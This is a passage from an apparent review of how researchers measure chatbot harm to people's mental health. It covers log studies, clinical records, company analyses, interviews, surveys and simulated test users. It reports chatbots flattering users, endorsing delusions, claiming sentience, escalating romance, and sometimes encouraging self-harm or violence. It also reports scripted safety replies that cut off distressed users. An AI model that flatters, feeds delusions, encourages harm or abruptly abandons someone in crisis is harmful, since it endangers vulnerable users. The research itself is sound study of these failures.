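kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

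The model labeled 53.4% of the messages "yes" and the people labeled 34.1% "yes", so chance would produce 48.9% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57 (more exactly, 0.566), where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers scored 0.613 among themselves on a version of kappa for three raters, so the model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

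The check was kinder to the model than it looks, because half of the 560 messages were ones it had already flagged. On the 280 messages the team drew at random, kappa was 0.448, and people confirmed only 19 of the model's 49 flags. Accuracy also varied greatly from code to code:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged over participants | Flags that people confirmed in the check |
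|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised the user's words back | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or went along with the user's ideas. The praise was certainly pervasive, but the figure for claims of grand significance is unreliable, since people rejected most of the messages flagged as making such claims and the researchers often disagreed about what counted. The results on sentience are much more reliable. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient,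 and all 19 users treated it as a conscious being at some point.

After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest as well within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

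Chatbots may keep people talking by declaring love, but romantic talk and longer conversations could also be linked for other reasons. A long conversation gives affection more time to develop, and someone who is already infatuated will both talk about love and stay longer. The analysis did not compare each participant's romantic conversations with their other conversations, so a few people who chat at length and often talk about love could produce much of the pattern. Moore and colleagues accept that these are correlations, and that talk of love and sentience could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

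The researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7%. It encouraged violence in 33.3%, although one passage of the paper gives this figure as 17%.

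These percentages are uncertain. Only three of the 19 people sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but most of the replies were labelled by the model alone. When people checked a sample, they confirmed only three of ten flags for encouraging self-harm and three of ten for encouraging violence, so the true shares could be much lower. But such replies did occur. One user, who believed that OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend, wanted to kill its staff, and the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

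### What a sample chosen for harm can tell

SPIRALS, the Stanford group behind the study, recruits people with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Air accident investigators choose their cases in much the same way, with good reason, because learning how disasters unfold requires studying them. If only one in many thousands of users becomes a severe case, a random sample the same size as the study's would almost certainly contain none.

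The study excluded every log without delusions, so it can't show how common such cases are. It also has no comparison group of people who came to no harm. Chatbots praise people during ordinary tasks such as writing cover letters, so without that comparison we can't tell whether praise in 65% of messages is unusual. One person supplied 31% of all the messages and two supplied nearly half, so the overall figures can differ from those for a typical participant. Romantic interest appears in over a fifth of all chatbot messages, but in only 9.1% for the average participant.

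A harder problem is whether the chatbots caused any of this. People have long built delusions around new technology, including radio and television, and some of these users might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for an answer in the order of the messages in the same 19 people's logs. They treated each delusional message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. For the user's messages, the model is roughly:

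log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + a × (fading sum of the user's own earlier delusional messages) + b × (fading sum of the chatbot's)

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets the separate influences add up. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. If chatbots merely echoed their users, b would be zero and the model would fit just as well without that term. When the researchers dropped it, the model fitted the logs significantly worse.

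Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them (5.68 against 1.25 on the log-odds scale), but their effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users faded more slowly and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The greatest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages, as it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had started.

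This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it isn't proof. Something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could make both sides' messages more delusional in the same order. Mehta and colleagues say that the decisive study would be an experiment that manipulates the chatbot's behaviour, which would be unethical to run on people. Their result fits Weilnhammer and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, since in the real logs, too, one bad reply tended to be followed by more.

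### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a study in which Sidse Godske Olsen and two colleagues searched health records from the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. They searched more than 10 million notes on 53,974 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

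Two of the researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The main problem was delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Smaller groups had other problems, including mania and compulsions. Some patients used chatbots to relieve obsessions or count calories, and others asked about methods of suicide.

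The notes also recorded good uses. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about a condition, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. Comparing the 38 with the 32 doesn't show that harms and benefits were about equally common, because a psychiatrist has much more reason to record that a patient's delusions involve ChatGPT than that the patient enjoyed talking to it.

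Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that figures from health providers are probably the best source of representative data on chatbot harm among patients. This is right in one respect, because the Danish patients did not volunteer because they felt harmed, and the search covered everyone in the service. (Reiter puts the number of people at 1.5 million, which is close to the population of the whole region.) But clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the Danish researchers warn against reading their results as a rate. Chatbots came up in the notes of about one patient in 430, but the patients' median age was 27, and far more of them must have used ChatGPT by the middle of 2025.

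So more than 38 patients would very likely have had notes that raised concern if anyone had asked about chatbot use. But chatbots may have made fewer than 38 patients worse. The researchers had no way to know how the same people would have fared without a chatbot, and a person who is becoming psychotic may already have a fully formed delusion before telling the chatbot about it.

A note also leaves out most of the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, points out that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. The psychiatrist then knows that a patient talks to ChatGPT every night but not that it has confirmed the patient's belief in a conspiracy. The Danish search would also have missed notes that named Replika or Claude without using the word "chatbot". Martin would have been in these records only if his doctor had referred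 him to a psychiatrist.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the senior researcher on the study, has called for clinicians to publish detailed case reports with their patients' consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication. His parents reported growing secrecy, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. A report like this includes the patient's history and treatment, which chat logs lack. But it can't show whether the chatbot is undermining the treatment or whether the illness isn't responding to treatment and is causing him to withdraw.

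*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, notes that there are few estimates of how common such use is among patients. Better estimates would require clinics to ask every patient.

### Millions of conversations that nobody reads

Companies hold far more conversations than any volunteer could donate. Anthropic studies its own with a tool called Clio, which uses a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Clio then groups similar conversations and summarizes each group, so researchers see counts and summaries without opening anyone's chat.

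Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined a sample of about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. Claude classed 2.9% of them, or 131,484, as "affective", meaning that the person wanted something like relationship advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. In some longer conversations, people who had come for coaching or counselling ended up seeking companionship.

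Which conversations count as affective depends heavily on the definitions in the classifier's instructions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reprints these instructions, which place requests for help with comforting messages to other people under "other", outside the affective categories. Martin's conversation could easily have been classified as "other" too.

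The finding that users' wording grew slightly more positive needs the same care. The model rated the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale, converted to run from −1 to +1. Anthropic instructed the model to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed, so the example in the instructions, "I feel such peace thinking about death", counts as positive. Clinicians can regard sudden calm in a suicidal person as a warning sign. Such cases are surely too few to explain the average, but they matter most for safety, and this measure would count them as successes. Anthropic also points out that people often open with a problem and discuss it more neutrally later, which would raise the score whether or not they felt better.

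The 2025 study left out delusions and extreme patterns of use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined delusions in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They studied disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly rated the potential for these outcomes, from none to severe.

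About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. In about one in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). An average over all of Claude's traffic is therefore a poor measure of the risk to people who come for emotional support.

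Some users returned to the conversation and described what had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way that did not seem their own, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

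That is plausible, but rare events are also easy to overcount. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from false positives alone. In the researchers' check, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose test on a four-level scale. The researchers say the study does not give high-precision estimates, and the rates are best taken as orders of magnitude.

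Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average only when they had acted on the chatbot's guidance and regretted it, or had accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could make it worse for the users most at risk.

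Neither study tracks users over time. The 2025 sample contains at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, which keeps heavy users from dominating the results but also means that almost everyone appears only once. The 2026 study also analyzed each conversation separately, because of privacy restrictions. If someone stops writing, researchers can't tell from the conversation whether that person got better, switched to another app, or died.

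### Who can see the logs

Normally only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, so outside researchers have to get it from one of them. OpenAI used its own access to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis, and Stamatis and colleagues relied on company access to audit 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health app.

Company researchers sometimes publish unfavorable findings about their employer's products. Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two outside institutions, reported that the potential for disempowerment appeared to have risen over a year of user feedback, for reasons they could not establish. They also published their classification instructions so that another company could repeat the study on its own chatbot. But outsiders can't check the original result against the same conversations, and the company decides which questions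 to study. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look back a year, its researchers had to use conversations that users had rated, which may overrepresent problems.

Chat logs donated by users are outside the company's control, but they have a different bias. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.ai users, researchers built a browser extension that 237 participants used to donate their chats. Donors were more likely than other participants to be single, had used the chatbot for longer, disclosed more about themselves to it and reported lower wellbeing. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results. Such a correction depends on what the researchers measured. If people withheld their most embarrassing conversations, or ones that frightened them, adjusting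 for age or relationship status would not recover the missing material.

A donated log may also be incomplete. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a tree, adding a branch whenever someone edits a message or asks for another answer, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch of each to analyze. They also left out messages hidden from users, such as system instructions, that can affect the replies.

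The studies handled consent and privacy differently. Moore's participants agreed to hand over their conversations for research, but the wives, bosses and sisters they had talked about did not. In Denmark, the region's legal office waived the requirement for patient consent, and in return the researchers could not share the data or give exact numbers for any group of fewer than five patients. Anthropic's staff relied on Clio to keep the sampled conversations private, and checked its accuracy by reading conversations that users had agreed to share. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use general-purpose chatbots for mental health, found that it was unclear where users' disclosures might end up, and recommended outside audits of how companies handle them.

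Researchers are therefore cautious about sharing logs. In August 2026, Moore's group released 725 excerpts from such conversations for testing chatbots, after reviewing and anonymising them by hand. Anyone who wants them must sign Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), which forbids attempts to identify the participants and restricts linking the excerpts to other data. The restriction is sensible, but it rules out most ways of learning what later happened to these people.

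Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. That would reduce researchers' dependence on volunteers, though a company can report only the harm it can see in the chat. To learn what happens to people afterwards, researchers need their permission to link their chat logs to other data. In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, participants shared their chats and filled in repeated questionnaires on depression and loneliness. The researchers matched the chats to the questionnaires using random identifiers.

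## The case for asking users

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes an American who turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis and grew frustrated "because it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The person never called, and went to sleep. Many audits would have rated those replies well for naming a crisis line, and a log would have shown only that the conversation stopped. The researchers learned about the frustration and what the person did next by asking.

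Much of what matters for safety happens outside the chat. Only the user can explain why they opened the app, how they took a reply, what they did next and who else they could have turned to. Martin's log would include his remark about being a burden on his sister but not his reason for making it to a chatbot, which might be that she is the person he normally confides in.

Users' own answers suggest that the scarcity and expense of therapy, a common explanation, only partly explain why people turn to chatbots for emotional support. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for support in the past year. Most of them (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both. When asked why they had gone to a chatbot instead of a person, 62.4% said they did not want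 to burden or worry anyone, and 30.7% said they could not afford professional help. The list of possible answers included more reasons about other people than about access, which may have widened the gap. About a fifth feared what would happen if they told a professional. One of them had nobody to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease during a hospital stay, which a crisis number would not solve.

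Asking users can also reveal benefits. Most audits test for failures, so a perfect score means only that the chatbot did nothing wrong by the test's criteria. A user can report that a conversation helped them through a bereavement, or that it led them to see a therapist for the first time.

### How nineteen interviews became four themes

*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) is one of the early interview studies of generative chatbots and mental health. The researchers advertised on user forums, on LinkedIn and at King's College London for people who had held at least three conversations of 20 minutes or more about their wellbeing with a chatbot. Thirty-five people signed the consent form and 19 turned up for interviews. Siddals spoke to each for between 49 and 112 minutes in early 2024, mostly about Inflection's chatbot Pi.

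The questions were open, such as "what did you like and not like" and "what changes did you see in your daily life", so people could bring up things the researcher had not thought of. Siddals then coded the transcripts line by line, and the team grouped the roughly 600 codes into four themes: the chatbot as an emotional sanctuary, its guidance, the joy of connection, and how the chatbot compared with a human therapist.

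Most participants said chatbots had improved their lives. One 44-year-old American, who had been through several losses in a row, said "I was not OK before". Others used a chatbot to prepare for therapy sessions or became more willing to open up to people. For one man, the chatbot made almost no difference because it did not help when his emotions were most intense.

The most surprising finding was that most participants' worst moments came from safety features, when the chatbot stopped responding to what they said and instead gave a scripted warning or told them to see a professional. One 18-year-old said it felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people". A woman in the Czech Republic, who had already called a crisis line that didn't help, had to argue with the chatbot before it would continue the conversation. Another participant began to avoid any subject that might trigger a warning.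 If many users do that, a safety feature could make danger harder to detect, and this would be hard to see in tests or logs.

An interview can also add context that changes how a reply is judged. Isabel, a 40-year-old in China, described her family to ChatGPT and asked whether to contact them again. It advised her to do so only in extreme situations. An auditor might well fail that reply, since ChatGPT had only one side of the conflict and still recommended cutting off nearly all contact. In her interview, Isabel spoke of violence and said the advice had freed her from guilt and fear. She also called the advice "pure science", which is a worrying reason to trust it. Her account is good evidence of what the advice meant to her, but much weaker evidence that it was sound.

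### What a small sample can establish

One clear account is enough to show that an experience exists. Several accounts can show how it usually unfolds and how it differs between people. But the share of interviewees who describe an experience is a poor estimate of how common it is among users, and it is even harder to interpret when an interviewee doesn't mention it.

None of the 19 described the threatening or manipulative behaviour that people had reported from some early chatbots. Siddals and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of absence, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that a random sample of n people contains nobody affected is:

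chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n

A sample of 19 users has a 38% chance of missing a harm that affects one user in 20, and an 83% chance of missing one that affects one in 100. These figures assume a random sample, but people who answer an advertisement on a chatbot's fan forum are far from random.

Coding also depends on who does it. Siddals did most of the analysis alone, though a colleague reviewed the codes, and disclosed good experiences developing and using such chatbots. Varadarajan's team, who built their questionnaire from Reddit posts, tested how far coders differ by having three researchers code the same 100 posts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.558 for broad categories and 0.481 for finer ones. The team therefore used the categories to organise the material and did not rely on them for counts.

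Interviews about painful subjects need safeguards too, and these affect what researchers can ask. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, interviewers gave participants numbers to call for help and told them that they could skip any question or stop early and still receive part of their payment. Given that choice, people probably skip the most distressing episodes.

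### Fifty-three accounts of a crisis

Ajmani's team asked people to write about their crises instead of interviewing them, because writing carries less risk of reliving a trauma and a survey is easier to quit than a conversation. Fifty-three adults recruited through Mental Health America, a US nonprofit, described their most memorable experience of using a chatbot in a crisis. Three researchers then broke each story into the same four parts. The team also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates.

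| Part of the story | What people reported |
|---|---|
| What set it off | Trouble with another person (40%), an existing condition getting worse (28%), general overwhelm (25%), active suicidal thoughts (8%) |
| Why they chose a chatbot | Fear of judgement (33%), nobody available (32%), fear of being a burden (26%) |
| What they used it for | Venting (44%), advice (19%), information about symptoms (11%) |
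| What they did next | A coping exercise (22%), professional care (20%), talking to a friend or relative (18%), going to sleep (16%) |

About 60% afterwards took what the researchers call a positive action, meaning one of the first three entries in the last row. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" to the morning, when they could phone a therapist. But readers of a mental health charity's newsletter know more than most people about where to get help, and some would surely have sought it anyway. People may also remember best the nights that ended well. There is no way to tell how many of the 60% acted because of the chatbot.

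None of the 53 people reported contacting a helpline, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one. This does not prove that crisis numbers are useless, because only four were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot and over half had never tried a helpline.

The larger survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had similar results. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, but those suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Participants who received a suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The chatbot may have prompted those contacts, or people with good friends may have talked about them and so received that suggestion more often.

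Participants also ranked six possible replies to a person who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. On average, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the three replies that pointed or handed the user elsewhere 1.30 places above the three that kept the conversation going. Among people with two or more markers of risk, the difference was only 0.07 places. These preferences suggest that the people a handover is designed for may be the ones most likely to leave when it begins, but they concern an imagined crisis and can't establish which reply would keep someone alive.

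### Looking back on a delusion

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who felt they had lost touch with reality during long involvement with a chatbot. The researchers recruited them through an online community for people with such experiences and spoke to each for 60 to 90 minutes.

Many of these users started with practical work, such as coding or a creative project. Their use then drifted towards emotional support, or towards building a grand theory with a chatbot that kept praising it. Some came to believe that the chatbot was alive. Several lost sleep or money, damaged relationships, or acted on the ideas by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. Audits that start with a user already in distress leave out this ordinary beginning, when a warning may be easiest to accept.

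The team's conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), also covers how people saw the episode afterwards. "I was just wrong," one said. Some had dismissed their families' worries while it lasted. Not everyone gave up chatbots after recovering. One participant was "too productive" with them to stop, and another tried to get the chatbot to help analyse what had happened.

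All nine could describe a delusion as a delusion, which someone in the middle of one usually can't do. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. It analysed 185 written reports sent to the Human Line Project, 95 from people who said a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others who knew someone affected.

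Loss of insight, meaning that a person doesn't recognise their beliefs as a sign of illness, appeared 38 percentage points more often in accounts by other people than in users' own. The gap was 54 points for social isolation and 29 for relationship breakdown. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who are unwell may not notice or report what is happening to them, and that relatives may write in about more severe or conspicuous cases. Both explanations are probably true. Either way, a study that relies only on users' accounts will understate the worst episodes.

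Relatives' accounts are also limited, because relatives rarely saw the conversations. The clinicians who rated the reports often disagreed about whether a short description amounted to a delusion (kappa = 0.52). The researchers treat the reports as an early warning and draw no conclusions from them about how common such harm is or what caused it.

### What people mean by "helpful"

Surveys reach many more people than interviews, but their questions are fixed. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025. They asked whether respondents had sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of the respondents, 13.1% had, and 92.7% of those found the advice somewhat or very helpful. In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, which added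 "stressed" to the list of feelings, the share who found it helpful was 91.7%.

That figure makes users sound more enthusiastic than they were. Only 25.0% chose "very helpful", while 66.7% chose "somewhat helpful". The only other option was "not helpful", so teenagers could not report that the advice had made them worse. The question also covers everything from exam nerves to suicidal thoughts. It measures opinion, and RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the press release for the later survey, warns that the high ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. For example, a teenager who wants to hear that a friend is entirely to blame for a quarrel will probably rate a chatbot that agrees as very helpful.

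An older result has had more influence on the debate about suicide. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% (about 30 people) reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them are right, the benefit is very large, and no audit of the time would have detected it.

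The survey is not enough to support the claim. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some would have subsided just as soon without Replika. The 3% is also not a success rate, because it is a share of all the students, not just those who had been suicidal. The survey covered only Replika users, so it may have missed students who stopped using it because it hadn't helped them. Later papers have sometimes left out these qualifications. Siddals and colleagues cite the survey as showing that generative AI "can help halt suicidal ideation", and the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites the same figure, then suggests that chatbots may work indirectly, by easing loneliness. The students' belief that Replika helped them is a good reason to run a study with a comparison group.

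Surveys can reveal more when they include questions about specific chatbot behaviour. In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of participants found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful that often. But when asked about specific behaviours, 54.0% reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Part of the gap arises because a single such experience was enough to count towards the 54.0%. Still, many people who were content overall had received replies that would fail an audit.

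Participants who had been suicidal in the past year reported about the same benefits as the rest, but more exposure to those three behaviours (by 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate difference) and more reliance on the chatbot (by 0.47). Among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in that year, 90.5% had met at least one of the behaviours. A company that tracked only satisfaction would miss these problems. The survey can't show whether chatbots respond worse to people at risk or whether such people have more conversations in which a bad reply is possible. How often people used chatbots for support made no detectable difference, so heavier use alone is an unlikely explanation.

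### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend asked to see Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, where she had confided in a therapist character called Harry.

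Her case shows that a person can tell a chatbot what she hides from everyone who might act on it, including her therapist. The therapist's notes could not have shown this. An audit could have shown how ChatGPT responds to messages like hers, but not that she had told no one else. The case also raises the question, which few tests address, of what a chatbot should do when someone in danger confides only in it.

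Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be right, since confiding in Harry could have given her just enough relief to keep hiding how bad things were. But people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed, and without ChatGPT she might have told nobody. The log fits both accounts. ChatGPT recommended the US crisis line, 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

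Mehta and colleagues point out that even a reply that seems to encourage a delusion doesn't by itself show that a different reply would have led to less delusional thinking. The same caution applies to the respondent who described a chatbot as a life-saving bridge. In both cases, someone who knows the events closely has judged what would have happened otherwise, but a single case has nothing to compare it with.

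### Who is missing, and how to reach them

The way a study recruits participants can decide its result. Siddals and colleagues advertised for people who used chatbots for their wellbeing and found 19 who were mostly grateful. Moore and colleagues advertised for people whom chatbots had harmed and also found 19. Both kinds of user exist, but comparing these studies doesn't show how common one is relative to the other.

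Surveys of regular users miss people who tried a chatbot and gave up, so they can overstate satisfaction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, surveyed 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support, a sensible group to ask about regular use. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot when they are low, 600 dislike it and stop, and 360 of the remaining 400 are satisfied. A survey of regular users would find 90% satisfaction, though only 36% of those who tried it were satisfied. McBain's surveys avoid most of this problem by asking whether people had *ever* sought advice. They still miss anyone too ill to answer, and in the later one about four in ten of the young people invited did not take part.

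Users' memories can also be unreliable. Varadarajan's participants had to recall a year of conversations, and Ajmani's chose their most memorable conversation. A person who has since recovered may remember the chatbot more favorably than one who has not.

Diaries can reduce this problem. If Martin had recorded in a researcher's app each evening whether he had used a chatbot, what about and what he did next, he would have described that day's conversation rather than last month's. He would also have answered before he knew how the week would end. But a nightly question about mood can change how someone behaves, and a researcher who asks about suicidal thoughts must be ready to respond to the answer.

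Repeated interviews would help researchers learn about people who stop using a chatbot or become ill, if they recruit participants early and find out why some drop out. Yang's participants could describe their episodes only afterward. An interview three months earlier might have recorded their beliefs while they still held them. Morrin and colleagues also call for studies that follow people forward in time.

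Another remedy is to start from a whole group and find the chatbot users within it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) did this with one of its two Belgian samples, a group of students, about 40% of whom qualified as users. Researchers can reach people who are more unwell in a similar way, by recruiting through clinics. In the German outpatient study, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 100 of 245 patients answered an open question about their use, and 17 of them described turning to a chatbot in acute distress or when suicidal. One had done so while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to". An advertisement on a fan forum would be unlikely to reach that patient. But most patients left the question blank, and the researchers say their figures do not estimate how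 common such use is, even in their own clinic. Recruiting through clinics also leaves out people who have never sought treatment.

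## Can simulated users and automated judges stand in for people?

Recruiting people who have been in a crisis is slow and delicate, but a language model can simulate one on demand. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's chatbot with VERA-MH, their suicide-risk test, costs about $220.

That price depends on replacing both the user and the clinician who would otherwise score the conversation with language models. Either replacement can fail on its own. The simulated user may send messages a real person wouldn't send, and the automated judge may give the wrong score even when the messages are realistic.

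### How lifelike clinicians find simulated users

SIM-VAIL, whose simulated users try to provoke safety failures, has the best realism ratings. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate its exchanges, and the 488 ratings averaged 4.15 out of 5. The clinicians chose the top rating, "Reads as genuine", 44% of the time and "Clearly artificial" 1%.

An earlier version of VERA-MH did less well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 90 complete conversations between chatbots and ten simulated users. The clinicians gave the users 3.43 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health problems, and 2.89 for the way they communicated. Their main complaint was repetition, which is hard to notice in a single exchange, so part of the gap between the two tests may come from how much the clinicians read. Communication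 scores also varied with the language model, averaging 3.21 when Gemini 3 played the user and 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 did.

Bentley and colleagues also checked whether the simulated users had followed their instructions, which gave each one a level of suicide risk and a style of disclosure, from guarded to open. The clinicians, who saw only the conversation, picked the intended risk level 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 cases where they picked a different level, they chose a lower one. A persona who is meant to be in immediate danger but seems merely unhappy gives the chatbot an easier test than the designers intended.

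The simulated users did worse on disclosure. Clinicians' ratings of how openly they disclosed matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time, and guessing among the three levels would be right about a third of the time. This is a bigger problem than the middling realism scores because the best-supported finding from controlled audits is that chatbots miss hints, and a test can measure that only if some of its users reliably hint. Bentley and colleagues accept that the result reduces confidence in this part of the test. The current version has more profiles, but adding profiles doesn't by itself make the guarded users disclose less.

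Belli and colleagues had to add instructions on style for their simulated users, because early versions wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, noted their state of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely.

Even so, Belli and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the realism ratings, because nobody has settled what the conversations should resemble. The clinicians probably know talk therapy best, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. Martin's opening request, for help with a thank-you message to his sister, would be a strange way to begin a therapy session, so a clinician who compared him with patients might well rate him as unrealistic. Weilnhammer and colleagues also describe their simulated users as approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients.

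Rating conversations one at a time also can't show whether simulated users, as a group, resemble the public. A hundred of them could each be believable and still be a poor sample if they all spell well and answer every question. Researchers have to compare a set of simulated conversations with a set of real ones to detect this.

### Simulated customers and real customers

Three studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people on ordinary tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a standard test in which an AI agent helps customers change flights or return goods. They had 451 people carry out the test's 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya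 and Nigeria.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, summarised what each person was trying to do, and told simulated users to attempt the same thing.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's turns that were short | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
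| Customer's turns that were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
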